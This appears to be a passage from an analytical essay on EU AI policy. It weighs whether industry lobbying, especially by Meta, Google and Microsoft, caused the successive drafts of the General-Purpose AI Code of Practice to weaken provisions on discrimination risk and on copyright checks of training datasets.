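Pressure from providers probably helped to weaken the Code, but there is no evidence that it did so through the workshops, and little evidence linking any particular change to Meta. Two provisions are the best test, because companies objected to both and every draft is public. One required providers of the most capable models to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. The other required providers to check whether third-party datasets complied with copyright law.

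| Text | Large-scale illegal discrimination | Copyright checks on third-party datasets |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | On the list of risks that signatories "will treat" as systemic | "a reasonable copyright due diligence" before signing a contract |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Still on the mandatory list | "a copyright due diligence", with assurances from the supplier and sample checks |
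| Third draft, March 2025 | Among other risks "for potential consideration" | "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" on how crawlers had collected the data |
| Final Code, July 2025 | Not a specified risk, but among the examples that signatories "will draw upon" | No such measure |

### Discrimination

The European Commission's first draft had six types of risk on its mandatory list, including large-scale illegal discrimination. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* shortened the list to five but kept discrimination. It explained that organisations might use a biased model to make important decisions about large numbers of people, or that developers might build many products on one model and pass its bias on to all of them.

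The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* kept four risks on its first list: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. It moved "risk to non-discrimination" to a second list, as an example. A provider had to select a risk from the second list only if the risk was specific to its model's most advanced capabilities and the provider could reasonably foresee that the model would pose it. Even then, the provider did not have to define tiers for the risk, which are the levels of danger that companies use to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

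Van der Geest of Article 19 told Corporate Europe Observatory that the providers themselves would decide what was foreseeable. She was right to worry, since a company that doesn't test for discrimination is unlikely to foresee it. But a provider that did foresee discrimination, and found that the risk met the other condition, had to assess it.

The final safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), has the same four specified risks, but its wording on discrimination is slightly firmer than in March. Non-discrimination is now one of the examples that signatories "will draw upon when compiling the list of risks". The chapter's list of possible sources of systemic risk now also includes capabilities that could cause serious and persistent violations of fundamental rights. A provider therefore has to consider discrimination but can still conclude that its model poses no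 systemic risk of that kind.

### Copyright checks

The copyright measure changed mainly in what providers had to find out. Corporate Europe Observatory summarised the change as one from "due diligence" to "reasonable efforts", which is too simple because the measure's heading in the second draft already began with "Make reasonable efforts".

Under the second draft, a provider acquiring a private dataset would try to get assurances from the supplier about the copyright status of the contents and whether the supplier had lawful access to them. It would make reasonable efforts to check that these assurances were plausible. Without sufficient assurances, it would examine the dataset's description and random samples of its contents.

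*Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025) replaced all this with the single question of whether the crawlers that collected the data had obeyed robots.txt, the file that lists what crawlers may not copy from a website. A provider could look for the answer on the supplier's website, and so meet the commitment without learning whether the dataset contained pirated books. The third draft also narrowed the complaints that rightsholders could make, as Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code* noted. They could now complain that a company had broken its commitments under the copyright section, but no longer about the unauthorised use of their works as such.

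The final Code dropped the measure on third-party data, according to an analysis by lawyers reported in Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories*. The lawyers saw this as a gap that could let unlawful material into training data. But they also found that the final text was stricter about piracy sites, requiring companies to exclude them, whereas an earlier draft had asked only for reasonable efforts to do so.

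Rightsholders also lost some transparency. COMMUNIA (2025), an association that campaigns for the public domain, found that the third draft dropped commitments to publish information about copyright compliance and instead set obligations between providers and rightsholders. The final Code kept this approach.

The third draft weakened a commitment to prevent models from reproducing protected works, changing "best efforts" to "reasonable efforts". It kept a separate requirement for providers to ban copyright-infringing uses of a model in their terms, except for models released under a free and open-source licence. Corporate Europe Observatory overstated the change when it reported that this ban had become a promise of reasonable efforts.

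### The Google and Microsoft papers

Google and Microsoft had asked for the change on discrimination. In confidential papers to EU member states, which Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl saw, both companies argued in identical wording for moving "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to the optional risks. On copyright, they objected that the proposed measures would make them prove their compliance and "reverse the burden of proof".

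This is the closest known match between a request and a change in the Code. The identical wording is good evidence that the companies coordinated, either directly or by using text a trade association drafted for both. But they sent these papers to governments, not to the Chairs. They may have repeated the request in the provider workshops, but no public record shows they did.

The match also doesn't prove that the request caused the change. Companies asked for many things, so some changes would have matched their requests even if the Chairs had ignored them. Other changes added to the companies' duties. The third draft required providers to keep records of serious incidents for 36 months instead of 12, after participants said that 12 was too short.

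### The Chairs' explanation

In the opening of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Chairs wrote that they had focused mainly on simplifying and clarifying the text and adding essential details. They also said the AI Act's provisions had "principally guided" them on what belonged in the Code. That guidance alone can't explain why discrimination came off the list, because the first two drafts contained almost the same sentence and still listed discrimination.

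The Chairs gave a more specific reason in a note below the new list. They had "sharpened" the list to focus on risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. Some of the risks they had considered before were serious, they wrote, but other parts of the AI Act or other laws dealt with them better. They mentioned the Act's rules for AI systems, the EU's data protection law and its two main laws on digital platforms.

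This is a reasonable reading of the Act, which defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities. An old and fairly weak model can reject job applicants because of their sex or ethnicity, so discrimination isn't specific to the most advanced models. The second draft itself had attributed the risk to models' "propensities" (tendencies) rather than their capabilities.

The other side also has a good argument. Recital 110 of the Act's preamble mentions harmful bias and discrimination, as CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) pointed out a week after the draft appeared. The Act's definition of systemic risk also covers harm to fundamental rights. The other laws are a poor substitute if many products inherit their bias from one model, because the company that trained the model is often best placed to find the bias.

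The Act allowed either choice, so lobbying could have affected the outcome. But the list of risks was already unsettled before anyone commented on the second draft. In a box in that draft, the AI Office warned that the list might belong in the Office's guidelines, since systemic risk had to mean the same thing for all providers, whether or not they signed the Code. That concern applied to the whole list, however, and the Chairs then removed only one of the five risks, discrimination.

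The Chairs explained the copyright change in much less detail. Peukert and Castets-Renard wrote that their section kept core elements of the earlier drafts "in a simplified and clearer form". They gave no reason in their introductory note for dropping the questions about copyright status and lawful access.

### Other routes to the drafters

Providers could also argue for changes in writing, like everyone else. The Chairs had 336 submissions on the second draft and may still have been working through the 354 on the first. They said in December that they had had little time between drafts and would consider the feedback more carefully before the third. In their notes on the third draft, they often attribute changes to "stakeholder feedback" without saying whose it was. In the note on the list of risks, they attribute the return of the name "loss of control" to this feedback, but not the removal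 of discrimination from the list.

Companies could also try to influence the Code through national governments. According to the European Commission, the Chairs presented the first draft to experts from the 27 member states on 27 November 2024 and outlined their work to the AI Board, where those states sit, on 10 December. Member states also had a say in approving the Code. Google and Microsoft therefore had good reason to approach them, but no known document shows a government passing on the companies' request.

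Trade associations also used this route. BusinessEurope, the employers' federation, told the Swedish ministry responsible for AI that copyright was the "make or break" chapter, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. A source at a non-profit told the campaign groups that the industry had also resisted outside evaluation, but far less than it resisted the copyright chapter.

The US government put pressure on the Commission directly. At the end of April 2025, Bloomberg reported that the US mission to the EU had sent a letter calling the Code too burdensome and pressing for a pause in the AI Act. By then the third draft was more than six weeks old, so the letter can't have caused either of the changes made in March. It might have influenced the final text, which dropped the measure on third-party datasets but made the wording on discrimination slightly firmer. But American pressure had begun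 by February, when Vice President JD Vance warned at the AI summit in Paris that EU regulation could "kill" the technology.

The Commission was changing course at the same time. Commissioner Virkkunen promised at the Paris summit that the Code would not create "any extra burden", about a week after Meta and Google had criticised it in public. The Commission's AI Office gave the Chairs legal advice and organisational support, so a political decision to go easier on companies could have reached the drafters through that office, even if no company had ever met them.

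The Chairs probably heard the same message through several of these routes. If they heard an objection from national experts, from their own legal advisers and in written comments, the provider workshops may have added little beyond the chance to reply on the spot.

### What can be traced to Meta?

No public document shows Meta asking for either change before the third draft appeared. That includes the quoted fragments of Meta's paper on the second draft.

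The treatment of open models is a better candidate. On 4 February, Meta's policy chief complained that the Code put unnecessary hurdles in the way of open-source AI. Five weeks later, the third draft exempted open-source models from the commitment to ban copyright-infringing uses. It also dropped a requirement to monitor models after their retirement, which the Chairs said "seemed hard to implement especially for open-weights models" (models that anyone can download). Open Future's *Is Web Scraping the Only Copyright Concern for AI?* (2025) also reports improvements for open-source developers in that draft, but describes the copyright chapter as a whole as much less ambitious.

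The timing is consistent with Meta's influence, and Meta had discussed the second draft with Peukert, who co-wrote the copyright section. But Mistral also releases open models and had the same reasons to object. The Chairs had asked in the first draft, long before February, how a provider could monitor an open model after releasing it, so Meta may have reinforced a concern they already had. Meta may also have gained little from the copyright exemption, because Llama's licence restricts some uses and might not count as free and open-source.

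Meta also stood to gain from the narrower check on datasets. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, it had used LibGen, a database of about 7.5 million pirated books, to train Llama 3. The random sampling proposed in the second draft would quickly have revealed the pirated books, while a question about robots.txt would not. But other companies that used data of uncertain origin had the same interest, and Meta's interest in the change is not evidence that it caused it.

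At least one copyright measure changed to Meta's disadvantage. The third draft required only "best efforts" to respect opt-out signals other than robots.txt, but according to Meta, the final Code made this a firm obligation. That change would be odd if Meta had strong influence over the copyright chapter.

The providers did not all want the same things, either. Hugging Face, which hosts open models and was on the reported invitation list, criticised the third draft in its commentary *EU AI Act* for weakening transparency requirements overall. It thought this would hurt smaller organisations, including small developers. Even if the workshops changed the text, the change could have come from a provider that disagreed with Meta.

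### Too narrow or too broad?

Eight current and former members of the European Parliament wrote to Virkkunen in March 2025 to express "great concern" about the treatment of fundamental rights. They argued that the drafts narrowed the law Parliament had agreed. In July, Meta complained that the final Code went far beyond the law.

The complaints concerned different measures, so both could be correct, and they don't show that the Code was about right. The Code could leave out a risk that the Act covers and still demand more outside testing than the Act requires. The parliamentarians have a fairly strong case on discrimination because Recital 110 mentions it. Meta's case on testing is weaker because the Act left the Code to spell out how providers should assess systemic risks.

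### Does Meta's refusal rule out influence?

Meta's refusal to sign is good evidence that it did not get the Code it wanted. It gave up the practical benefits of signing, and the final text still contained measures it disliked.

But the Chairs may have made concessions to Meta that were too small to get it to sign. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the drafters didn't want to give the companies everything, "but enough to get them to sign". Google and Microsoft did sign, so concessions may have worked with them. Meta's influence on the text can't be measured, because nobody knows what the Chairs would have written if it had stayed silent.

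Meta's threat not to sign the draft as it stood may even have helped its competitors. It gave the Commission more reason to persuade the other large providers to sign, and Google was also casting doubt on its participation. If so, Meta's pressure would have weakened the Code mostly to the benefit of companies that signed it.
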